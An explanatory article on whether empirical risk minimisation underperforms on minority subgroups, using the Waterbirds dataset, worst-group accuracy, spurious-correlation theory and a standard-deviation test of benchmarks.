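# Does empirical risk minimisation fail on minority subgroups? Evidence from between-group variability in accuracy

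## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what is a worst group?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. A developer collects labelled examples, picks a measure of error, and runs an optimiser that adjusts the model to make its average error over all the examples as small as possible. Every example counts equally. This suits many purposes, but the average can be low even when the errors are concentrated in one small part of the data. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have worried that ERM produces models that are accurate on most photographs, patients or online comments but poor on a minority of them.

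*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) proposes a way to check whether ERM fails on minority subgroups without a new training method. The check is to train a model with ERM, measure its accuracy on each group separately, and see how much the accuracies differ. The terms used in this check are easiest to learn from one small dataset.

### The Waterbirds dataset

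Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study image classifiers that rely on the background instead of the object. They cut out birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which come with an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenery from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The task is to classify each bird as a water bird, such as a gull, puffin or mallard, or a land bird. Any species not on the list of water birds counts as a land bird.

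An image's label is the correct answer, either water bird or land bird. Its background is an attribute, which is any property other than the label. A group is a subset of the data on which researchers measure accuracy separately, usually all the examples that share one combination of label and attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the water birds in the training set on water backgrounds and 95% of the land birds on land backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the resulting training counts. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, gives the test counts.

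| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 |

A minority group is a group with a small share of the training data. Waterbirds has two, land birds on water and water birds on land. Each contains about 5% of the birds of its type, but there are fewer water birds than land birds, so only 56 water birds appear on land.

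Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave the test set a different make-up from the training set, splitting each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. With the training proportions, the test set would have held only about 64 water birds on land, too few to measure accuracy reliably. They could choose the split only because they were making the images themselves, since nobody can produce more ordinary photographs of a rare group on demand. Later papers, including *Just Train Twice* (2021), which proposes a rival training method, kept the same split, so their results are at least measured on the same images.

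*MaskTune* (2022), another paper on training methods, points out that some of the dataset's backgrounds may already contain birds, so an image labelled "land bird" can also show a water bird. It also reports that some land birds have the wrong label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces these wrong labels to a text-matching error. The original script searches species names for "tern", finds it inside "Western", and so labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as water birds. Matching whole words instead lowers the share of water birds from about 23% to 21.1%. The change is small, but it affects the smallest group, water birds on land, because a classifier that correctly recognises a meadowlark in a forest is marked wrong in that group.

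### The average loss, sorted by group

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $\theta$ for the parameters of the model. A loss function $\ell$ assigns each example a number, near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. With $n$ training examples, ERM picks the parameters

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

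In statistics, "risk" means expected loss. The developer would like to minimise the risk over every input the model will ever receive, but uses the average loss on the training examples as a substitute, which is why the method is called "empirical".

Groups appear nowhere in this formula, but they are easy to bring out. Suppose the training data fall into $G$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$, and let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss within that group. Adding up the same terms group by group gives

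$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

This is exactly the same sum in a different order, and it shows that the optimiser weights each group by its share of the data. For Waterbirds, the weights are 0.730 for land birds on land, 0.220 for water birds on water, 0.038 for land birds on water and 0.012 for water birds on land.

The largest weight is about 62 times the smallest. So if a change to the model lowers the loss on land birds on land by 0.01, the average loss still falls even if the loss on water birds on land rises by 0.6. This imbalance is the main reason for worry about ERM, but it doesn't prove that ERM fails on small groups, because a model flexible enough to do well on all four groups doesn't have to do worse on one to do better on another.

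### Worst-group accuracy, and how an average hides it

Training minimises the loss, but people mostly judge a finished classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. The per-group accuracy $\text{Acc}_g$ is that share within group $g$, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these, $\min_g \text{Acc}_g$.

A classifier could ignore the bird and predict "water bird" whenever the background is water and "land bird" whenever it is forest. On data with the proportions of the training set, it would be right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. But its accuracy would be 100% on two groups and zero on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A classifier that misclassified every water bird on land and no other images would have a higher overall accuracy, 98.8%, but its worst-group accuracy would also be zero.

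Published averages for Waterbirds need care for the same reason. Since the test set is balanced and the training set is not, Sagawa and colleagues average the four groups' test accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set. Roder and Schweighofer use the plain accuracy over the test images, because in some of their experiments whole groups are missing from training.

The choice of weights makes a large difference. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports group accuracies for one classifier (not a plain ERM network) on 1,000 of the test images. Accuracy is 97.6% and 98.2% in the groups where bird and background agree, 70.5% and 77.0% where they conflict, and 84.7% overall. Weighting the four group accuracies by the training shares gives an average of about 96.5%. This widens the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 14 points to 26,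 even though the model and its mistakes are the same.

Writers often confuse the worst group with the minority group. A minority group makes up a small share of the training data, while the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy on the test data. They can be different groups. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues used a training method that favours small groups. When they made it favour those groups too strongly, accuracy improved for water birds on land at the expense of land birds on land, the largest group.

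Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the groups. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues usually used four groups, defined by two hair colours and two genders. In a side experiment, they combined hair colour with five other attributes to form 64 groups. Splitting a group into smaller ones can never raise worst-group accuracy, because the original group's accuracy is an average over its parts, so at least one part must have the same accuracy or lower. With fine enough splits, a researcher will nearly always find a group with low accuracy.

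### Spurious correlation

The classifier that uses only the background relies on a spurious correlation, which is a link between label and attribute that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and fails in some groups. Bill shape also correlates with the label, but it is a feature of the bird itself. A sparrow is still a land bird when the background is a lake.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation in terms of probabilities. In training, the attribute is much more probable given the label than it is overall, and in testing its probability does not depend on the label. Waterbirds fits this description. In the training set, 95% of water birds have a water background, compared with 26% of all images. In the test set, both figures are 50%.

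The link is just as strong in the direction a classifier would use, from background to bird. In the training set, 98% of the birds on forest backgrounds are land birds, and 85% of those on water backgrounds are water birds. In the test set, about 22% of the birds on either background are water birds, so the background carries no information about the label.

A model that has learned to link background and bird can still predict the type of bird from the background when the bird is removed. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* includes such a test, in which the classifier saw only what remained after masking out the regions it had been relying on. It still scored 90.6% and 97.3% in the groups where background and bird agree, but only 30.3% and 34.5% where they conflict, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the model itself selected the masked regions, parts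 of the bird may have remained in some images, but the pattern is what one would expect if the classifier relied heavily on the background.

Low accuracy on a group can have other causes. Land birds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training images, so a model can favour that label regardless of the background.

### How the failure became common belief

Researchers had worried for several years that models fail on rare kinds of example before Sagawa and colleagues published memorable figures on the problem. Their ERM-trained network reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. The gap was 54 points on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are the smallest group. It was 17 points on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

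Waterbirds and CelebA became standard tests, and other researchers began to include the lesson in the background sections of their papers. For example, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) state in one sentence of *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that minimising the average loss often leads to poor performance on minority subgroups, before turning directly to remedies.

The two usual remedies are group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and reweighting. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. Reweighting keeps the average but weights each example by the inverse of its group's size (or its class's size). With group weights, 56 water birds on land count for as much in total as 3,498 land birds on land.

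Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare such methods on equal terms. This public library contains 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, and 20 training methods, including ERM. Bell and colleagues later took most of the benchmarks for their check from it.

By then there was some reason for doubt, since Bell and colleagues cite two benchmarking studies in which carefully tuned ERM was surprisingly robust. The phrase "worst group" is also a problem, because any list of unequal numbers has a lowest entry. A model with group accuracies of 90%, 91%, 91% and 92% has a worst-group accuracy of 90%. One can report that figure, rank methods by it and design a remedy for it without asking whether the lowest group differs from the rest in any way that matters. This leaves open whether there really is a worst group, and how one would tell.

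## When does minimising average error sacrifice a small group?

A training method sacrifices a group when another available predictor would have much lower error on that group but higher average error. ERM gives a small group little weight, but this harms the group only if lowering the loss on one group raises it on another, which is not always the case.

### When one predictor is best for every group

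For a predictor $f$, let $R_g(f)$ be its risk in group $g$ and $\pi_g$ the group's share of the population. Like the training loss, the average risk is a weighted sum over the groups:

$$R(f) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \pi_g R_g(f).$$

Suppose that one predictor $f^*$ has the lowest possible risk in every group. Average risk is the sum of the group risks, each weighted by the group's share of the data, so $f^*$ also has the lowest average risk. Any predictor that ties with $f^*$ on average must tie with it in every group, because it can't offset a higher risk in one group with a lower risk in another. This is true whatever the groups' shares. If the model can represent $f^*$ and there is enough data for ERM to find it, a group with 0.1% of the data gets its lowest possible risk, just as a group with 90% does.

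This happens, for instance, whenever the input determines the label, as it would if a bird's shape always revealed its type and the network could detect the shape. It can also happen with noisy labels, even when the training data contain a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies inputs with two parts. The core feature, such as a boat in the foreground, determines the label apart from random noise. The spurious feature, such as blue water behind the boat, correlates with the core feature but gives no further information about the label.

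They fit a linear model by least squares, which is ERM with squared error. To measure how far the model relies on the background, they swap the core feature for an unrelated one, in effect putting a truck in front of the blue water, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". A model that relies on the background still leans towards "boat", and the covariance is positive. For plain least squares they prove that the covariance is exactly zero on average over the label noise. Write $Z$ for the matrix of training inputs, $\theta^*$ for the true weights (zero on the spurious feature) and $\varepsilon$ for the noise. The fitted weights are

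$$\hat{\theta} = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top \varepsilon,$$

and the second term averages to zero. When the examples greatly outnumber the input dimensions, the covariance is also close to zero in almost any single training run. A link between background and label in the training data is therefore not enough to make ERM use the background.

### Why no group can gain for free

Often no single predictor is best for every group, so the one that minimises average risk, $f_{\text{ERM}}$, is a compromise. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that if every group has positive weight in the average, any predictor whose group risks differ from those of $f_{\text{ERM}}$ has a higher risk than $f_{\text{ERM}}$ in at least one group.

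To prove it, suppose that some such predictor $f$ had $R_g(f) \le R_g(f_{\text{ERM}})$ in every group. Since the two predictors do not have identical risks in every group, at least one inequality is strict. Multiplying each by $\pi_g$ and adding them up gives $R(f) < R(f_{\text{ERM}})$, which contradicts the choice of $f_{\text{ERM}}$ as the minimiser. In economic terms, $f_{\text{ERM}}$ is Pareto optimal, meaning that no group's risk can be lowered without raising another's. The lemma concerns risk over the whole population, so it holds only approximately for a model trained on a finite sample.

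The lemma does not protect small groups, because it sets no minimum on the other group's loss. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and a predictor has zero accuracy on it. Another predictor would raise that accuracy to 90% but lower everyone else's by one percentage point. Switching to it would add 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 points to the average and subtract 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 points, so the predictor with zero accuracy on the small group has the better average.

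The same proof works for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer the ones ERM uses. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show this for two groups that must share one linear predictor. As the weight on one group moves from 0 to 1, the best predictor moves along a curve of Pareto-optimal compromises. If one group makes up 90% of the population, ERM gives it a weight of 0.9, but a developer who wants to treat the groups equally can choose 0.5, which also satisfies the lemma.

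Replacing ERM with group DRO can reduce accuracy on a group the developer has overlooked. Gourabathina and colleagues use the lemma to show that there is always some group whose omission from the group DRO objective has one of two results. Either ERM already minimises the incomplete objective, or some minimiser of that objective is worse than ERM for the omitted group. In one of their simulations, a known group had 1,000 examples, an overlooked group had 200, and two spurious features pointed in opposite directions in the two groups. On the overlooked group, ERM reached 84.9% accuracy and group DRO reached 49.1%.

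### Bird shape against background

A small example shows how ERM can leave a group with zero accuracy. Suppose water birds and land birds are equally common, and a classifier can use two signals from each photograph. The bird's shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time, because some birds are blurred or half hidden. The background indicates it 95% of the time. For a given label, the two signals err independently. A thousand photographs then divide as follows.

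| Shape indicates | Background indicates | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Correct label | 855 |
| Wrong label | Correct label | 95 |
| Correct label | Wrong label | 45 |
| Wrong label | Wrong label | 5 |

The background and the shape disagree on 140 of the thousand photographs. Following the background gives the right answer on 95 of these (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10), and following the shape does so on the other 45 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.90). When the two signals agree, following either gives the same answer. The rule with the lowest average error therefore uses the background alone.

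Like the background-only classifier on Waterbirds, this rule is right on 95% of photographs but wrong on every one in the mismatched groups, where bird and background conflict. A rule that uses only the bird's shape is right 90% of the time in every group. Switching to it would raise accuracy by 90 points on the mismatched 5% of photographs and lower it by 10 points on the other 95%, so average accuracy would fall by five points.

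Networks usually train on cross-entropy loss, which scores the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The model with the lowest average loss uses the shape as well as the background. The background multiplies the odds of a label by 19 (0.95 to 0.05), and the shape multiplies them by 9 (0.90 to 0.10). If the two signals agree, the odds are 171 to 1. If they conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the background, a probability of 68%. The model is much less confident about a puffin in a forest than about one at sea, but it still labels the puffin in the forest a land bird, so accuracy on the mismatched groups stays at zero.

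Now let the shape be right with probability $s$ and the background with probability $b$. Following the background gives the better average when

$$b(1-s) > s(1-b), \quad \text{that is, when } b > s.$$

If the background is right only 85% of the time, then in every thousand photographs there are 85 where only the background is right and 135 where only the shape is right. The rule with the lowest average error therefore uses the shape and is 90% accurate in every group, so the mismatched groups no longer do worse. The switch is abrupt because each signal has only two values. If the signals varied by degree, accuracy in the mismatched groups would decline gradually as the background became more reliable.

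In terms of group size, ERM sacrifices the mismatched groups when their share of the photographs, $1-b$, is smaller than the share for which the shape is wrong, $1-s$. If the mismatched groups make up 5% of the photographs, ERM sacrifices them when the shape is right 90% of the time, but not when it is right 99% of the time. Group sizes alone are therefore not enough to predict whether ERM will fail.

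More data with the same mix does not fix the failure. In a million photographs, the shape and background signals conflict in about 140,000, and the background is right in about 95,000 of those. A larger sample only makes training more certain to learn the background rule. The developer has to change the mix, change the weights, or make the shape easier to read. With equal weight on matched and mismatched photographs, the background is right only half the time, and the shape rule becomes the best one.

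### More imbalance cannot narrow the gap

The example suggests that the minority's disadvantage grows with the majority's share. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a similar result for two groups. A two-valued spurious feature always equals the label in the majority group and is always the opposite in the minority group. The two labels are equally common within each group. If the majority makes up a share $\rho \ge 1/2$ of the data, the correlation between feature and label is $2\rho - 1$, so a 95% majority gives a correlation of 0.9.

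Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the majority and minority risks, let $\rho$ be the majority's share, and let $f_\rho$ minimise $\rho R_1(f) + (1-\rho) R_2(f)$ over a fixed set of predictors. Kim and colleagues conclude that, if the risks are finite and a minimiser exists, $R_2(f_\rho) - R_1(f_\rho)$ never falls as $\rho$ rises. So if the two risks are equal when the groups are the same size, the minority's risk is at least as high as the majority's at every larger $\rho$.

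The proof compares two shares, $\rho_1 < \rho_2$, with minimisers $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each minimiser does at least as well as the other at its own share:

$$\rho_1 R_1(f_1) + (1-\rho_1) R_2(f_1) \le \rho_1 R_1(f_2) + (1-\rho_1) R_2(f_2),$$
$$\rho_2 R_1(f_2) + (1-\rho_2) R_2(f_2) \le \rho_2 R_1(f_1) + (1-\rho_2) R_2(f_1).$$

Adding the two lines, collecting terms and dividing by $\rho_2 - \rho_1$ leaves

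$$R_2(f_1) - R_1(f_1) \le R_2(f_2) - R_1(f_2).$$

These steps don't use the spurious feature, which matters only for the correlation formula, so the inequality holds for any two groups, whatever the source of the conflict between them. The result is also weaker than it may sound, since "never falls" allows the gap to stay at zero. In the bird example, the gap in error rates between matched and mismatched photographs is zero for every majority share below 90% and 100 points above that.

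Kim and colleagues also show that when the group mix changes after training, the average risk can change by at most the distance between the old and new mixes (half the sum of the absolute changes in group shares) multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest group risks. For the background rule, moving from a 95–5 split to an even one is a distance of 0.45, and the group error rates differ by 1, so the limit is 45 percentage points. The rule reaches this limit, as its error rises from 5% to 50%.

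Their simulation is less clear-cut than the bird example but shows a similar pattern. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, while the test set had all four in equal numbers. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% on the worst group. TabPFN predicts by comparing a new row with labelled examples instead of minimising the loss on them, so this is only indirect evidence about ERM.

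### One model for two different groups

In the bird example, shape meant the same thing in every group. A different conflict arises when the correct rule differs between groups and one model has to serve them all. Fallah and colleagues give the example of lending, where credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. US lawyers commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding a separate model for each group.

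Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, set up a simple version. The outcome is $\beta_1^\top x$ plus noise in the majority and $\beta_0^\top x$ plus noise in the minority. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with unit variance and that data are unlimited. A single linear model with weights $\beta$ then has an average error, beyond the noise, of

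$$\rho\lVert \beta - \beta_1 \rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert \beta - \beta_0 \rVert^2,$$

which is lowest at $\beta = \rho\beta_1 + (1-\rho)\beta_0$. This leaves the minority with an extra error of $\rho^2 \lVert \beta_1 - \beta_0 \rVert^2$ and the majority with $(1-\rho)^2 \lVert \beta_1 - \beta_0 \rVert^2$. With a 90% majority, the minority's extra error is 81 times as large.

More data with the same mix of groups doesn't help either, and a larger model helps only if the inputs reveal which group an example belongs to. Maity and colleagues give both groups the same distribution of inputs, which they describe as the worst case because no model can tell the groups apart. If the inputs differ, a flexible model can in effect learn a separate rule for each group, so it no longer has to trade one group's accuracy against the other's.

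Too few minority examples can cause a failure even when the groups do not conflict, because ERM may not yet have found the predictor that is best for everyone. Fallah and colleagues study a shared model estimated from a finite sample. Estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the weighted average barely changes. Each group's contribution to their bound on the distance from the intended compromise shrinks with the square root of that group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples from the group.

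In this case more data helps, but slowly for the smallest group. At the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, a hundred extra photographs would include about one water bird on land. If the two groups need very different rules and the developer has no other information about their inputs, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting similar numbers of examples from each, even when one group has more weight in the objective.

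### Features that are simple to learn

Training lowers average loss, but it also favours some predictors over others that fit the data about as well. This can lead a model to use a spurious feature that exact minimisation would leave out.

One explicit source of such a preference is a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which developers often add because it tends to lower test error. Bombari and Mondelli show that their least-squares model ignores the background when $\lambda$ is zero but generally starts to rely on it once $\lambda$ is positive. A patch of blue water varies strongly along a few directions, so even a small weight on those directions changes the output a lot. The model can therefore use the background to fit part of the label while adding little to the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of the spurious feature by its variance along its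 strongest direction.

One experiment used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Evening out the variance of the backgrounds before training made them harder to learn. The more the variance was evened out, the less the model relied on the background, but its loss on ordinary test images went up, because the boats in the test set were also mostly on blue. There is also a proof that, for a large enough sample, the value of the penalty $\lambda$ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore end up with a model that uses the background to some extent.

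Neural networks can behave this way with no explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks that relied on the spurious feature in coloured digits and in the boats and trucks, even when $\lambda$ was close to zero. To explain this, they analyse a random-features model, a network whose first layer stays at its random starting values while the last layer is trained. With far more parameters than examples, such a network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a positive penalty, even if the developer set none. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function, the non-linear step between the layers. In their simulation, the penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh function, and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature. For a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost vanished. By their formula, the built-in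 penalty also shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the input dimension, so extra data weakens this effect.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result about stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step optimiser that trains most networks. In the problem it studies, the optimiser prioritises a spurious feature that correlates directly with the label. This feature is much simpler than the XOR rule, under which the label depends on whether two inputs differ and neither input is informative alone.

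### Very large models that memorise the exceptions

A network with far more parameters than training examples can reach zero training error in every group. On Waterbirds, this includes the 240 training images in which bird and background conflict. The network can classify these images correctly by learning what the birds look like, or by relying on the background and memorising the 240 exceptions. Training accuracy is the same either way, but memorising the exceptions does not help the network classify new photographs.

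*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a follow-up by several of the researchers who built Waterbirds, finds that whether a model relies on memorising depends on how far the majority outnumbers the minority in the training data and how little noise the spurious signal contains. With a large majority and little noise, a model that follows the spurious feature has few exceptions left to memorise. The paper's analysis of a linear model attributes the harm to a bias in training towards solutions that memorise fewer examples.

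*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some evidence of such memorising inside networks. It reports that networks fit minority training examples by storing them in particular parts of the model. Intervening on those parts lowered accuracy substantially on minority groups but hardly at all on majority groups.

The 2020 paper found that minority error rises with model size under reweighting, but this does not show that larger models make ERM worse. A small model cannot fit every training image, so extra weight on minority examples makes it fit them better at the expense of others. Once a large model fits every image, the loss is close to zero in all groups and the weights have almost no effect. ERM does not upweight minority examples, so it has no such advantage to lose. As Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Effect of Model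 Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, the 2020 paper also found that ERM performed poorly on the worst group at every model size.

Pham and colleagues then ran a wider set of ERM experiments, varying the depth and width of image and text networks on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks. Some networks started from random weights and others from pretrained ones. Increasing network size did not lower worst-group accuracy in any setting. Among pretrained networks, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. A 152-layer ResNet had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. In a separate experiment that widened only the last layer, worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed around 50% once the layer had more than about a thousand features.

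The theory by Maity and colleagues is partly consistent with this. In their random-features model for regression, where the output is a number, adding parameters beyond the point of zero training error lowers the minority's error or leaves it unchanged. In classification, more parameters help the minority if the angle between the two groups' weight vectors, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, is acute and harm it if the angle is obtuse.

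In the bird example, suppose the correct rule gives the bird's shape a weight $u$ in both groups, and gives the background a weight $v$ in the majority and $-v$ in the minority. The dot product of the two weight vectors is $u^2 - v^2$, so the angle between them is obtuse when the background has the larger weight. Real networks differ from this model in many ways, and Maity and colleagues leave the classification case as an open problem. They also warn against treating model size as a remedy, since large ERM models generally still have a high minority error.

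## How does the spread of group accuracies test for this failure?

Predicting whether ERM will fail on a group requires knowing how reliable each signal is and how easily the network learns it. Nobody knows this in advance for a real dataset, so Bell and colleagues train a model and measure the result.

### Why a benchmark needs ERM to fail

Bell and colleagues test benchmarks rather than ERM itself. They define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods, usually worst-group accuracy. If ERM already does about equally well on every group in a dataset, remedies such as group DRO and reweighting have no gap to close, so there is little point in ranking them on it. Bell and colleagues therefore require that ERM's accuracy differ between groups on a benchmark, a requirement they call ERM Failure.

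There is reason to doubt that every benchmark can expose this failure. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets whose test data differ in kind from their training data. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best known results on all seven. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, 2025) attributes such results to the benchmarks. If models rely on spurious correlations, their accuracy should drop when those correlations change. Yet ERM often has the highest accuracy on the shifted data, which suggests that many test sets lack the change that would expose the problem.

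A small change to the training data can hide the failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes experiments on coloured digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed in one test set. The training methods did far worse on that set than on the others. When the training data also included a set with a reversed link, the worst accuracy came much closer to the median, and the standard deviation across the sets fell to single digits.

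*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, had already applied a rule like ERM Failure. It left out datasets where the change did not lower standard models' performance much, including several versions of Amazon and Yelp reviews.

This rule makes sense for choosing tests of remedies, but it limits what the chosen benchmarks can show about ERM. If researchers keep only the datasets on which ERM fails, the failure rate among them doesn't indicate how often ERM fails on ordinary data. The benchmarks that Bell and colleagues started from have a milder form of this problem because, as they note, researchers typically design such benchmarks so that conventional training does badly on some groups.

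### The procedure

Bell and colleagues take their training procedure from SubpopBench. For ERM it has five steps:

1. Draw 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. Train a model with each.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on every group in a validation set, separate from the training and test data. Keep the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy.
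3. Train a model with that combination three times, using a different random seed each time.
4. Measure the test accuracy on each group and average it over the three runs.
5. Take the standard deviation of these averages over the groups.

The models are a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet for images and the language model BERT for text. If $a_g$ is the averaged accuracy on group $g$ and $\bar{a}$ is the mean of the $G$ values, the spread is

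$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(a_g - \bar{a})^2}.$$

Step 2 favours ERM because it picks the settings that work best for the worst group, which a developer without group labels can't do. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training, using many training methods and six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group test accuracy 15.0 points below the best achievable, on average. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels, left it 1.8 points below. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points. So ERM may do worse on small groups in ordinary use than in this test. But if the accuracies are still unequal after such favourable tuning, careless tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

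The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters, because averaging over runs first cancels group differences that change from run to run and keeps those that ERM produces consistently. Suppose one run scores 90% and 80% on two groups and another scores 80% and 90%. Each run has a spread of 5 points, but both groups average 85%, so the spread of the averages is zero.

The formula weights every group equally. On Waterbirds, water birds on land have the same weight as land birds on land, although the test set contains far fewer of them. The mean $\bar{a}$ is therefore the expected accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group. Yang and colleagues call this adjusted accuracy.

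Bell and colleagues take a high spread as a sign that some groups do worse than others, and a low one as a sign that there is no real "worst group". They compare the benchmarks with one another, without setting a threshold, and reject one whose spread is very low. Anyone applying the test to a new dataset must therefore decide what counts as low, which may depend on the use. A three-point spread could matter a great deal in cancer screening but hardly at all in sorting holiday photographs.

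### Different accuracies, same spread

Suppose a model has accuracies of 95%, 92%, 88% and 69% on four groups. The mean is 86%, and the groups differ from it by +9, +6, +2 and −17 points. The squares of these differences are 81, 36, 4 and 289, which add up to 410. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a spread of 10.1 points.

Many statisticians would divide by $G-1$ instead, which is 3 here and gives 11.7. This is the usual choice when the groups are a sample from a larger set, while dividing by $G$ is suitable when they are the only groups of interest. Bell and colleagues do not say which they use. Dividing by $G-1$ always gives a larger figure, by 41% with two groups, 15% with four and 3% with sixteen, so the choice matters most for benchmarks with few groups. The calculations below divide by $G$.

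A second model could have 96.1% accuracy on two groups and 75.9% on the other two. Each group is 10.1 points from the mean of 86%, so the spread is again 10.1, but the worst group's accuracy is almost seven points higher than in the first model.

A group with unusually high accuracy also raises the spread as much as one with unusually low accuracy. Accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 99% have a spread of 8.2 points, and so do accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 61%. The lowest accuracy is less than five points below the mean in the first case, where three groups share it, but more than 14 points below the mean in the second, where only one group has it.

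The spread also does not depend on how accurate the model is overall. Taking 20 points off every group's accuracy leaves the spread unchanged, and a model that scored 69% on all four groups would have a spread of zero. The spread would therefore be a poor target for training, since a developer could lower it by making the model worse on the groups where it is most accurate.

### What the spread implies about the worst group

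Although the spread does not determine the worst group's accuracy, it does limit how far that accuracy can be below the mean. Suppose one group is $d$ points below the mean. Differences from the mean always add up to zero, so the other $G-1$ groups must be above it by $d$ points in total. The sum of their squared differences is smallest when they share this total equally, with each group $d/(G-1)$ above the mean. The sum over all the groups is then

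$$d^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{d}{G-1}\right)^2 = \frac{G}{G-1}\,d^2.$$

Dividing by $G$ and taking the square root gives the lowest possible spread:

$$s \ge \frac{d}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

In the first model above, $d$ is 17 and $G$ is 4, so the spread must be at least 9.8. The actual spread of 10.1 is only slightly higher because the other three groups have similar accuracies.

Rearranging the bound shows that no group can be more than $s\sqrt{G-1}$ below the mean. The spread also sets a minimum distance between the worst group and the mean. If the worst group is $d$ below the mean, the spread is largest when $G-1$ groups are $d$ below it and the remaining group is $(G-1)d$ above it. The spread is then $d\sqrt{G-1}$, so the worst group must be at least $s/\sqrt{G-1}$ below the mean.

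The table applies both limits to a spread of 5 points. Each benchmark's number of groups is its number of labels multiplied by its number of attribute values, both of which Yang and colleagues list.

| Number of groups | Example | Worst group is below the mean by at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | Waterbirds | 2.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 6 | MultiNLI | 2.2 points | 11.2 points |
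| 12 | CheXpert | 1.5 points | 16.6 points |
| 360 | NICO++, if every combination occurs | 0.3 points | 94.7 points |

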